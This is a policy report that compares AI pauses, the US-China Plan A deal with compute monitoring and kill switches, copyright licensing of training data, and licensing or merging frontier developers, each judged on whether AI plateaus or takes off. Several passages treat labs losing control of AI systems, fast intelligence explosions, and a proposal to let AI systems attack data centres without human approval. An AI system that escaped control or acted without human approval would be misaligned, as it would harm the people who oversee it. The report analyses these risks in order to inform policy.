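The best wait is longest when safety work moves at an intermediate speed. If the work is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. Bostrom also accounts for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives, since few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them. This reluctance makes the waits somewhat longer, while assuming that life would be much better after a successful launch makes them shorter.

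This version assumes that the launch is possible today and that safety progress is constant. Bostrom then considers the periods before and after artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of tasks people can, becomes available. Before AGI, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Afterwards, they can examine the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall", with very rapid progress for some weeks or months and fast progress for about another year. He expects progress then to return to roughly its earlier pace for several years and finally to become very slow.

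A month's delay therefore gains the most safety just after AGI arrives. In most of Bostrom's cases, the best pause at that point lasts between a few months and a few years. If the decision-maker can also influence when AGI arrives, Bostrom finds that it is often best to speed up development beforehand to reach that point sooner.

The advice depends heavily on the windfall, which is plausible but assumed. Following it would also mean pausing when a pause is hardest to arrange. In a rapid takeoff, the period between AGI and something far more capable lasts months or less, so a government that began drafting rules when AGI appeared would probably finish too late.

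If nobody knows how dangerous the system is, it is better to let test results determine the length of a pause than to fix it in advance. In another version of the model, researchers run a test each time they cut the risk by a further fifth, and the chance of failing equals the true risk. A system with an 80% chance of causing catastrophe fails four tests in five. The best policy is then to launch early after a run of passes and keep working after failures. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

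### Counting only people alive now

All of these results count only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom says so and leaves future generations for later work. This choice matters greatly because extinction would take some decades of life from each existing person and prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later. Bostrom cites his own 2003 paper, which argued that if future generations are counted, even very long delays can be best when they make extinction less likely.

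If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait in the model is eight months, because 2.5% of the people who might have benefited die during each year of waiting. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would replace that 2.5% with the yearly chance that something other than AI ends humanity. If that chance is 0.1%, and a successful launch would remove it, the best wait is 29 years, by which time the risk from AI has fallen below 1%.

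Existing people's interests in a pause differ with age and health. Those who are old or gravely ill may die during even a short pause, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for a safer launch. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and often less time left. To the objection that old people care about their grandchildren, he replies that young people also care about their parents, so the two may roughly cancel out.

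Another objection is that a life of about 70 years is already full, so extra centuries are worth little. If that is right, it is best to wait much longer. Bostrom thinks people who say this are picturing extra years of illness and loneliness, and he points to a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but weaker evidence that they would risk everyone else's lives to live longer.

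### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several are about timing. A pause that comes too early may look pointless, so people refuse a later one that would have helped. Campaigners can also lose credibility if governments ignore them and no catastrophe follows. A pause also prolongs exposure to dangers from existing AI that a better system might have reduced.

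Other problems come from what the pause leaves out. An exemption for national security would push work into military programmes, with less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety work. Badly drafted rules could slow useful applications and occupy safety staff with paperwork. If chips and algorithms keep improving while training stops, capabilities could jump suddenly when the pause ends. In an extreme case, the pause could last until ordinary consumer hardware can run a dangerous model, at which point nobody could control it.

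The effects of a pause also depend on who takes part. Work may move underground or to less careful countries, and countries that sign an agreement may cheat or fight over accusations of cheating. Strong enforcement reduces those risks but increases others. It requires powerful surveillance, and a temporary ban that applies everywhere can easily become permanent because no country is left where development could continue.

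The simplest pause is for the leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, but Bostrom notes that present leads last only a few months. A moratorium by one government could last longer but would carry more risk of bureaucracy and militarisation. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, the two countries might agree to stop large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. Bostrom gives no probabilities for the 14 harms he lists, so his list is more useful for designing a pause than for deciding whether to have one.

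### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a slowdown in much more detail. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group. The plan is a year-by-year story about what governments should do. Developers would have built superintelligence in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040.

In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026) explains how countries that distrust each other could keep such a deal. Only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips, so inspectors at the factories could follow new chips to registered data centres. The two governments would trace existing chips through sales records, and the AI Futures Project thinks they could find 98.5% of them. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the monitoring hardware would initially cost a few billion dollars and might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost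 of each new data centre.

The monitoring would distinguish between training and use. In an August interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo said that data centres serving customers would stay private, with slow connections between their chips to make them very inefficient for training. Everything that happened in research and training centres would become public. Anyone could then check how a company had trained its models, and companies in other countries could catch up.

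Under the deal, AI keeps improving, mainly because developers use more chips, while governments hold back progress in algorithms. Kokotajlo regards this as a controlled increase with pauses at key points. Both countries raise the permitted level of AI together until the mid-2030s, then hold it at about the level of the best human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs work inside guarded data centres on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend.

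The preference for hardware rests on two reasons. First, with plenty of chips, developers can run very large models that reason in readable text, instead of smaller models that reason in strings of numbers no person can follow. Second, a secret project can copy algorithms more easily than it can acquire chips.

Alexander gives several reasons not to simply stop for fifty years. Treaties can collapse. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, although the START nuclear weapons agreements held for decades. A country could also hide the remaining 1.5% of chips and use them to develop a dangerous AI, which the AI Futures Project estimates would take somewhat more than a decade. Training also gets cheaper, so controls on large data centres eventually stop working.

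### If the deal breaks down

Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought, *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, compares the plan to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood. Under the plan, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about another hundredfold by 2040. The essay uses an AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about 5 times faster, so the first hundredfold increase would make it about 25 times faster, and the two together about 600 times faster. Speaking to Lawfare, Kokotajlo guessed 3 times faster for each tenfold increase. The table shows how long an explosion would take with more compute if it would take a year with 2030's compute.

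| Deal breaks down in | Compute compared with 2030 | Length at 5 times faster per tenfold increase | Length at 3 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 41 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4.5 days |

A reader commenting on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that some steps, such as waiting a week for an experiment's results, take a fixed time however many chips there are. If such waits make up a tenth of the year's work, the explosion would take about seven weeks after a breakdown in 2033 and five weeks after one in 2040, even on the higher estimate. The objection undermines the figure of 14 hours, but five weeks is still very little time for governments to respond.

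Extra chips also increase the number of companies and countries that could start an intelligence explosion. Banned algorithms accumulate too, since companies have to publish them even if the two governments forbid their use. Anyone who broke the deal could use them all at once.

Forethought says the harm depends on what would have happened without the deal. If an intelligence explosion was coming anyway and was 99% likely to cause extinction, making it 100 times faster would do little additional harm. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented any software intelligence explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10%, the extra chips could cause a fast explosion.

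A made-up example shows how the same deal could help in one case and do harm in another. Suppose the risk of extinction is 5% if the deal lasts. In the first case, the risk is 99% without a deal and 100% if the deal breaks down, so the deal is worth making unless it is about 99% certain to fail. In the second, the risk is 10% without a deal and 50% if the deal breaks down, so the deal reduces the overall risk only if its chance of failing is below about 11%.

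This is one of the clearest reversals in the literature, but it isn't purely about speed, because the danger of AI also differs between the two cases. If the default risk were 10% in both, extra chips could make a breakdown worse even if an explosion had been coming anyway, but they would add less harm than if a shortage of chips would have prevented the explosion.

The AI Futures Project's main answer is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country could destroy the data centres its rival had built since the deal began, leaving both with roughly the compute they had at the start. New centres would have kill switches that both countries could use. In case somebody sabotaged the switches, the United States would build its centres in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the other side could easily seize or destroy them.

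Forethought doubts that this would work quickly enough. If an intelligence explosion takes days, inspectors might not detect it until it was nearly over, and the country responsible could copy its new models elsewhere before losing its data centres. An even harder problem is that a leader might not give the order. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back from attacking for fear of retaliation. Here the same fear could stop the injured side from enforcing the deal, because it would lose its own data centres if it destroyed its rival's.

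The incentives for China look especially weak. By 2040, it would have more than half as much compute as the United States, but only a tenth as much if both countries lost everything built under the deal. Forethought adds that chip factories and robots would also have to be destroyed, because they could quickly replace the data centres, and by then they might make up most of the physical economy. It suggests letting very reliable AI systems attack the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but people would have to trust AI with a decision at least as dangerous as those the deal is meant to prevent.

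Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the kill switches are a fail-safe, and that Plan A could go ahead without them, but at greater risk. If the deal broke down and both countries feared a race, they might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway. A switch would be a less dangerous way to disable them. This is a good reason to install the switches, but it doesn't address the worry that a leader would hesitate a few days too long.

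### Freezing chips instead of algorithms

Forethought tentatively prefers the opposite arrangement. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories, then allow AI to improve slowly through better algorithms. Much less compute would have built up if the deal failed. However, the AI might be harder to understand, and secret projects could copy the algorithms. These drawbacks led the AI Futures Project to choose hardware instead. In response, Forethought suggests better security, and methods that work well only on very large or specialised computers.

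The strongest part of its argument is that freezing chips is easier to undo than building them. If governments start with a freeze and find that the new models are too hard to control, they can build more chips and rely on those instead, although this takes time. If they start by building chips and find that inspection doesn't work, they have to persuade owners to destroy very valuable data centres and factories. When nobody knows which approach is safer, it makes sense to start with the one that leaves both available.

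Readers of the AI Futures Project's launch post went further and asked why the two countries wouldn't dismantle the chip supply chain. One reader doubted that regulators could keep up with algorithms. In the reader's example, an Indian company publishes too little about a method that makes its model more capable. The American regulator's 200 staff are busy with complaints about bias, persuasion and harm to fish from an ocean data centre. By the time anyone acts, several other companies have copied the method.

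Chips and lithography machines are easier to find and count. The same reader estimates that rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to repair a broken agreement. The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but warned about secret projects. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips would give little advantage if chips were plentiful, but perhaps a large one if almost none were left. Another reply was that a deal achieves less if nobody uses the extra years to develop and benefit from better AI.

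The choice between dismantling the industry and allowing it to grow a hundredfold depends partly on whether inspectors can reliably find hidden chips. Dismantling it is safer if they can, but otherwise a country that hid some chips would have an unusually valuable advantage.

### A pause during a plateau

If AI progress stalls in 2027 and governments, unaware of this, stop frontier training in 2028, the pause achieves little for safety because no dangerous new system was about to appear. It also avoids the largest harm in Bostrom's model. He points out that 170,000 people die every day, but those deaths count against a delay only if superintelligence would soon have prevented them. The remaining downsides are mostly the expense of running the pause and the harm it does to useful work.

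If progress has stalled, the harm from a pause depends on what it stops. A limit on the largest training runs would do little harm, since those runs had stopped producing much better models. A limit on research into algorithms would prevent companies from making existing AI cheaper, though it could also stop someone from finding a method that ends the plateau. A freeze on chips would keep AI expensive but reduce the compute available if such a method appeared. Under steady progress, any of these would do more harm, because it would delay the benefits of new models.

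Plan A would be an especially bad policy if AI progress plateaued. American companies would have published their research and moved data centres to Mongolia to prevent something that wasn't going to happen. The plan also relies on rapid economic growth to keep public support. Kokotajlo expects AI at the level of the best human experts to make the economy grow so fast that governments try to limit growth to one doubling a year. If AI stayed near its late-2026 level, there would be no such growth to share.

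Supporters admit this. Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that if AI leads only to some appealing innovations in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and "none of this really matters". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks superintelligence is probably coming soon, does not endorse the plan but wants people to consider it seriously. He writes more directly in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that people who disagree about superintelligence "should absolutely not want to implement Plan A, or anything like Plan A". He comes close to saying that the plan would help if AI takes off and do harm if it doesn't.

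The break-even formula shows why the two sides are still arguing about different things. If a pause loses 2 units in a plateau and gains 50 in a takeoff, it is worthwhile when the chance of takeoff exceeds 2/52, or about 4%. Many sceptics would agree that the chance is at least that high. But if the risk of the deal breaking down reduces the gain in a takeoff from 50 units to 3, the threshold rises to 40%. A sceptic who doubts that the deal would work can therefore oppose Plan A without being certain of a plateau.

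Someone who expects current methods to stall can still favour limiting chip production, even if they see little point in stopping the next training run. A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that today's language models learn deep new skills too slowly to set off an intelligence explosion soon. This reader worries that the models' commercial success is paying for an enormous stock of chips, which developers could use to exploit a later discovery.

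A pause also makes a plateau harder to recognise, because once large training runs stop, nobody finds out whether the next one would have produced disappointing results. If governments have promised to wait until AI is safe, a lack of progress could look like the result of a successful policy even if progress had already ended on its own.

### Proposals in 2026

The proposals under discussion in late 2026 share the language of "pacing" but differ in timing and scope. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The draft treaty associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is older and goes furthest. Its best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

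| Proposal | When it would apply | What it would restrict | Who would take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Later, if necessary | Automated AI development | The United States and other countries |
| Amodei's plan | When a much stronger model appears | Risky training, and using the new model to build the next | Frontier developers under US law |
| Plan A | From about 2029 | Algorithms, and the permitted level of AI | The United States and China, then others |
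| MIRI's treaty | Now, with no end date | Advanced AI, its computing infrastructure and research into algorithms | All countries |

The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The tools would provide the ability to slow down, which would do little harm if AI stalled and could be vital if it accelerated. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed the letter, which he found encouraging because companies had until recently seemed committed to racing. The proposal's weakness is that a government may build such tools and then decline to use them.

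Amodei wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Of the four proposals, Amodei's is closest to Bostrom's advice to stop late and briefly, because Bostrom expects the most safety progress in the first weeks with a new system.

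The wait would also slow development proportionally more when development is faster. If a new generation of AI takes a year to build, 90 days makes each step a quarter longer. If automated research cuts that to a month, the same 90 days makes each step four times as long. If progress plateaus, no model arrives that is much stronger than the last, so the wait delays nothing, although companies still have to pay for assessments and tests.

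The weak point of this policy is that two 90-day waits or three 60-day waits could use up the American lead over China, which Kokotajlo puts at about six months, unless Chinese developers also slowed down. Even so, he now thinks Plan A should have included more serious domestic regulation before its deal with China, because a country that has already restricted its own companies may find it easier to reach such a deal. After an incident in July involving OpenAI's systems and Hugging Face, he raised his estimate of the chance of Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate for an unrestricted race from 30% to 20%.

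The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Stopping all three would avoid the build-up that worries Forethought. But in a plateau, the treaty would do the most harm of these proposals, because it would hold back chips and research when the only safety gain would be protection against an unexpected breakthrough. Bostrom notes that the treaty has no time limit, although Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

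The AI Futures Project takes a full shutdown seriously but fears it would be unstable and hard to win support for. Supporters hope a long pause would leave the world better prepared. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post observes that Europe has become far more peaceful and democratic since 1926. The reader would feel much safer about restarting AI if the United States and China were as friendly as France and Germany are now.

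Soares doubts that anybody can make AI safe with methods like today's, and this question interests him more than how quickly AI improves. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, he predicts that people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks trying it would not necessarily be fatal, because the attempt might produce evidence that persuaded governments to shut development down.

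## Requiring licences for training data

Copyright law restricts AI companies less directly than a pause that orders them to stop. It raises the price of the books, articles, pictures and music they use to train models, or makes some of it unavailable. Developers copy works to assemble a dataset and again during training, and copying normally needs the owner's permission.

This report makes the argument that licences help if AI stalls and do harm if it takes off by combining claims that people have made for other reasons. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (May 2025) and the UK Government's impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), are both long official studies, but neither compares the two futures. The UK Government comes closest when it lists as an uncertainty that synthetic data, which is training material generated by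 a model, could change how much developers need human work.

### Who pays under each rule

| Rule | What a developer must do before training | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in consent | Find each owner and agree terms | Developers, before the model earns anything |
| Compulsory licence | Pay a fee set by law; owners can't refuse | Developers, at a predictable rate |
| Opt-out | Leave out works whose owners have objected | Owners, who must object, and developers, who must check |
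| Fair use without payment | Nothing, if the courts agree that the use is fair | Owners, who receive no fee, and anyone who ends up in court |

If copyright owners must opt in, finding them can cost more than paying them. Meta told the U.S. Copyright Office that nobody could locate everyone who wrote the product reviews and casual posts that models learn from. Collecting societies, which already license music to radio stations and shops on behalf of many owners, can replace thousands of negotiations with one. Under *extended* collective licensing, a society's licence covers every owner in a sector except those who withdraw.

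The U.S. Copyright Office recommends that government leave the licensing market alone for now. It would consider extended collective licensing where ordinary deals prove unworkable. It is more wary of compulsory licences, which take years to design and are hard to change once an industry relies on the rates.

European Union law lets anyone mine works to which they have lawful access unless the owner has opted out. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief paid for by Meta, calls this balanced but accepts that it gives up some of the economic gain from unrestricted mining. Opting out also depends on signals that software can read, usually a file called robots.txt. Only a website's operator controls that file, so an illustrator whose drawings appear on other people's sites can't use it. Opting out also doesn't affect models that developers have already trained.

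Fair use is an American defence that courts apply case by case, weighing four factors. The U.S. Copyright Office expects the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market to count most. It thinks non-commercial research that doesn't reproduce the works is likely to be fair, but that copying pirated books to generate competing ones probably isn't if the developer could reasonably have bought a licence.

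### The courts and the British government

The largest payment so far was for pirating books rather than for training on them. In 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco, William Alsup, found that Anthropic had broken no law by training its chatbot on copyrighted books, but had wrongfully acquired millions of them from pirate websites. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the resulting settlement received final approval in July 2026. Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion for more than 482,000 books, or about $3,000 a book. Authors and publishers have filed claims for 91% of the books.

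In September an American appeals court ruled on AI training for the first time. ROSS Intelligence had trained a legal search tool on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw service. The court held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) that this was not fair use, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance criticises the decision as a disservice to fair use.

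It is unclear how broadly the ruling applies. The judges stressed that ROSS's product was not generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. An American developer can therefore still hope to train without paying, provided it gets its copies lawfully and doesn't build a substitute for what it copied.

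Britain has not decided what to do. The government had preferred a training exception with an opt-out, but it abandoned that preference in its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 18 March, and there is no current proposal for an exception. According to DLA Piper (2026), the creative industries strongly opposed the opt-out, while AI developers warned that keeping or tightening the present law would make Britain less competitive. In August, replying to Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, the government said it would change copyright law only if it was confident the changes were workable. In October, the House of Commons letter *AI and copyright* (2026) asked which minister was responsible for the subject.

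Meanwhile, IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) describes a leaked Australian plan for a similar opt-out.

A British rule would have little effect on frontier AI unless it also covered imported models. The UK Government knows of no frontier training in British data centres. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* explains that the picture agency Getty Images failed in 2025 to persuade the High Court that the developer Stability AI had infringed its copyright in the UK, and took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. One option in the impact assessment would cover imported models by requiring any model sold in Britain to have licences for its training data, wherever the developer trained it. Some companies might then withdraw their models from Britain.

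### What licences would cost

Developers spend little on data. The UK Government puts the worldwide market for AI training datasets at £2.2 billion in 2024, about 1% of the £197 billion invested in AI that year. Staff, hardware and energy cost far more. But this share is low partly because developers have taken so much material without paying, so it is a poor guide to what they would owe if they had to license everything.

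Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, gave the U.S. Copyright Office a much larger figure. It said that any scheme paying owners more than a negligible amount would cost developers "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year". The firm was arguing against licences, so its figure is better treated as a high estimate than as a forecast.

Suppose that even royalties of that size came entirely out of the $730 billion or so that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest this year. If chip purchases fell by 14% and stayed that much lower, the world's stock of AI chips would eventually be 14% smaller than it would have been. Because the stock doubles every seven months, it would reach any given size about six weeks late.

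| Royalties per year | Share of $730 billion | Eventual delay |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion (one Anthropic settlement every year) | 0.2% | Less than a day |
| $10 billion | 1.4% | 4 days |
| $100 billion | 14% | 6 weeks |
| $300 billion | 41% | 5 months |

These delay estimates are rough because the four companies also invest in things other than AI, and they could raise prices or borrow instead of buying fewer chips. The delay would also shrink if investment kept growing while royalties stayed fixed. The cost might be harder for a single developer to bear. The settlement equals about eight days of Anthropic's revenue at its current rate, but a yearly bill of $10 billion would take 15% of its annual revenue at that rate.

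A strict consent rule could have a larger effect by making some data unavailable at any price. Anthropic told the U.S. Copyright Office that if training always required a licence, developers couldn't use most works, because nobody actively manages the rights to them. Developers have an interest in saying this. The Copyright Office points out that some AI systems have been built entirely on licensed or public-domain works, though it also warns that a model for simple jingles needs much less data than a leading language model. If leading models do need text that can't be licensed, opt-in consent could delay the next one by far more than the table indicates.

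### If AI levels off

Human writing is scarce in some plateau scenarios, including one from the Centre for Future Generations. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that, between 2026 and 2032, developers would reach the point of training on roughly all the public text people have written.

Public text is also becoming harder to collect. The UK Government quotes an estimate that 79% of the top news websites already use some protection against AI scraping. Cloudflare, a company that manages part of the internet's infrastructure, has begun blocking AI crawlers from creators' work by default unless the AI company pays. Reddit stopped letting crawlers collect its users' posts freely and sold licences to OpenAI and Google. Owners who control access can therefore charge for it even where copyright law lets developers train on the work without a licence. A legal right to payment matters most to people whose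 work is already spread across sites they don't control.

If AI progress stalls, the strongest argument for licence fees is that they keep people writing. The UK Government cites research by Goldberg and Lam, which suggests that overly permissive copyright could reduce the supply of human work that future models depend on. Even if models stopped getting more capable, they would still need this year's news, court decisions and software manuals. If chatbots take a newspaper's readers without paying the newspaper, the chatbots may eventually have fewer reliable news reports to draw on.

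Licence fees help creators only if the money reaches them and is large enough to matter. If five developers each paid $3,000 for a new novel, the author and publisher would share $15,000, which might help a novelist who expects few sales. For a photograph or a blog post, the fee would be tiny. Hugging Face warned of the "worst of both worlds", in which licences cost enough to exclude all but the largest developers but add almost nothing to creators' incomes. UK evidence gives this worry some support. Content companies with British parent companies made about 14 major reported deals in 2024, all with four American AI companies, and it is often unclear whether freelancers received anything.

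The type of fee matters too. In a plateau, developers have less reason to train large new models, so a charge for each training run would bring in less money just as creators came to depend on it. A share of revenue would keep paying creators for as long as people used the models. It would also suit small developers, who would owe little until they had customers. Ed Newton-Rex, who suggested revenue sharing to the U.S. Copyright Office, said that some small companies already do it. Revenue sharing is harder for open models, because the developer may earn nothing from other people's use of the model and can't track that use.

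Legal uncertainty can also exclude small companies. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, notes that ROSS closed its search platform in 2021, citing the cost of being sued, five years before it lost the appeal. A known fee might have been easier to survive than a long lawsuit. But if the law required opt-in consent, an owner could refuse to license a competitor. A compulsory licence would prevent such refusals, although it is rigid.

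Biga argues that creators do not need training licences to be protected, because copyright still applies to a model's output. That protects a songwriter whose song a model reproduces, but it does less for one whose income falls because models generate millions of songs in a similar style. The U.S. Copyright Office thinks this kind of harm can occur even when no output closely resembles a particular work.

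In a plateau, a revenue share run by collecting societies probably does some good, while requiring consent for every work could protect the largest companies from competition. Whether a licensing rule helps depends more on its design than on how long the plateau lasts.

### If AI accelerates

A software intelligence explosion would probably depend less on new human writing. Developers can use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score, often from a program that checks the answer. They can also train on synthetic data, and AI systems can search for better algorithms. Licence fees for novels and news articles would not make any of these methods much more expensive.

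The leading companies also have models they trained before any new rule. They could use these models to produce synthetic data, unless the law treated that data as derived from the original works. The U.S. Copyright Office discusses a similar problem, "data laundering", in which a commercial developer gets material through a research body that claims a non-commercial purpose. It suggests examining the financial ties between the two when one gives the other datasets, synthetic data or model weights. When a company uses synthetic data it made itself, there may be no transfer to examine.

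Revenue sharing, the most attractive design in a plateau, would be especially weak if progress accelerated. A laboratory that kept its best model for internal research would earn no direct revenue from it, and so might owe nothing while using it to help build its successor.

The costs would fall mainly on new developers and researchers. New developers would have to buy data that established companies had copied for free. Anthropic argued that a general licensing requirement would particularly harm AI safety research, because only the richest organisations could afford to study large models. The U.S. Copyright Office replies that academic research may well be fair use and need no licence, which answers much of Anthropic's objection as long as the law keeps that exception.

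Countries with strict rules might also fall behind. On the table's assumptions, royalties of $100 billion a year would use up about six weeks of America's lead over China, which Kokotajlo puts at six months, while $10 billion a year would use up four days. Someone who thinks the lead is vital should therefore worry about the larger bill but hardly at all about the smaller one.

Some people told the U.S. Copyright Office that requiring licences for training data would greatly slow AI, and they opposed the requirement for that reason. One of them, Van Lindberg, said that it would stop most AI research and development in the United States. Someone who fears a takeoff could accept that prediction and support licences because of it. Copyright owners, however, say that AI companies can easily afford to pay. If they are right, licences would do little to slow AI.

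Licences are also poorly targeted for this purpose. They would probably cost a company that generates songs or illustrations more, relative to its other expenses, than a laboratory automating its own research. They could even push research in a dangerous direction, toward synthetic data and reinforcement learning, the methods a takeoff is likely to use. The U.S. Copyright Office expects legal incentives to influence how much effort companies put into training with fewer unlicensed works, and some of that effort would go into these methods. A deliberate slowdown can restrict them directly.

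The forecast matters little if the effect in a takeoff is this small. Under the break-even formula, a well-designed licence that gained 2 units in a plateau and lost 0.1 in a takeoff would be worth having unless the chance of takeoff exceeded 2/2.1, or about 95%. But a rule requiring consent for every work might delay frontier AI by a year or more if the United States and the European Union enforced it on imported models as well as their own, and if developers are right that they can't train without unlicensed text. If they can replace that text, the delay might be very small.

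## Licensing developers or merging them into one national project

Governments could decide who may build frontier AI, either by requiring a permit or by merging the leading companies into a single state-backed project. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have said that such restrictions could help if AI becomes superintelligent and do harm if it remains an ordinary technology.

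### Permits and mergers

A licence can cover developing a model or releasing it. The Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill from Bernie Sanders and two House Democrats, would cover development. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI and could change the definition of "advanced" as the technology improved. Laboratories would have to give the department complete access to their data centres and other infrastructure. The worst offenders could spend 20 years in prison.

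Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, say the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

Controlling release makes sense if most harm comes from products that people use. In a takeoff, however, a company could keep its best model private and use it to build the next one, so a rule that applied only at release would miss the main danger. Requiring permits for training could prevent this, but the regulator would need to know who had enough chips for a large run and what they were doing with them. An earlier model bill from the Center for AI Policy, which Mowshowitz summarises in *RTFB*, included hardware monitoring, emergency powers and a dedicated agency.

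A national project would replace several competing laboratories with one. The government would pool their chips and staff, protect their models with its own security services, and decide what to build and when to stop. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a report for MIRI, describes a more ambitious version in which the United States races to build advanced AI and then uses it to control AI development everywhere.

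Public ownership alone would not merge developers into one national project, because five competing laboratories would remain competitors even if the government held shares in all of them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reports that Trump is open to partial government ownership of AI companies.

The public argument over nationalisation includes an unstated disagreement about how powerful AI will become. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't control. Thierer (2026), in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, compares it to earlier communications technologies, which also led to calls for central control. Neither claims that the right policy depends on how AI progresses, but their comparisons suit different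 forecasts.

### What fewer developers would achieve in a takeoff

Suppose five laboratories are about to build systems that can take over AI research, and each has a 10% chance of losing control of its system. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one laboratory loses control is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, compared with 10% if there is only one laboratory. The comparison overstates the benefit of a merger, because laboratories use similar methods and might all make the same mistake. But competition may make each of the five less careful than a single laboratory would be.

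Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) describes several possible benefits of a merger. A single project would have no domestic competitors to race. It would probably have fewer systems to protect from spies, more money to protect them, and access to the government's best security. Pooling chips might also extend the American lead over China, which would allow a longer pause between human-level AI and superintelligence. If something went wrong, the government could stop work with one order.

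Licensing offers some of the benefits of a merger. If a regulator suspends every company's licence at once, no company has to fear falling behind a domestic rival, though foreign rivals remain a concern.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for any policy that limits how many people can obtain powerful AI. Their examples include licences to build or distribute it, export controls and bans on open weights. They accept that such policies would be appealing, and possibly necessary, against a superintelligence, because governments could watch a handful of developers. But they think these policies would make ordinary AI more dangerous by concentrating the market. Conversely, they say open models help society cope with ordinary AI but could release a superintelligence that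 nobody controls.

The ordinary dangers they have in mind come from people using AI for terrorism, attacks on democracy and, most often, business practices that increase inequality. Concentration makes some of these dangers harder to resist. If thousands of applications rely on one model, a single flaw exposes them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only the permitted companies' employees would have the deep access that some safety research needs. Governments that relied on keeping AI scarce might neglect other defences, and would be badly prepared if somebody leaked a model's weights or found a much cheaper way to train one.

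Narayanan and Kapoor prefer several regulators, ideally in competition, to one in charge of everything. A single licensing office would depend on a few companies for most of its information, and those companies would benefit from rules too expensive for smaller rivals to meet. They would therefore have both the means and the motive to capture the office.

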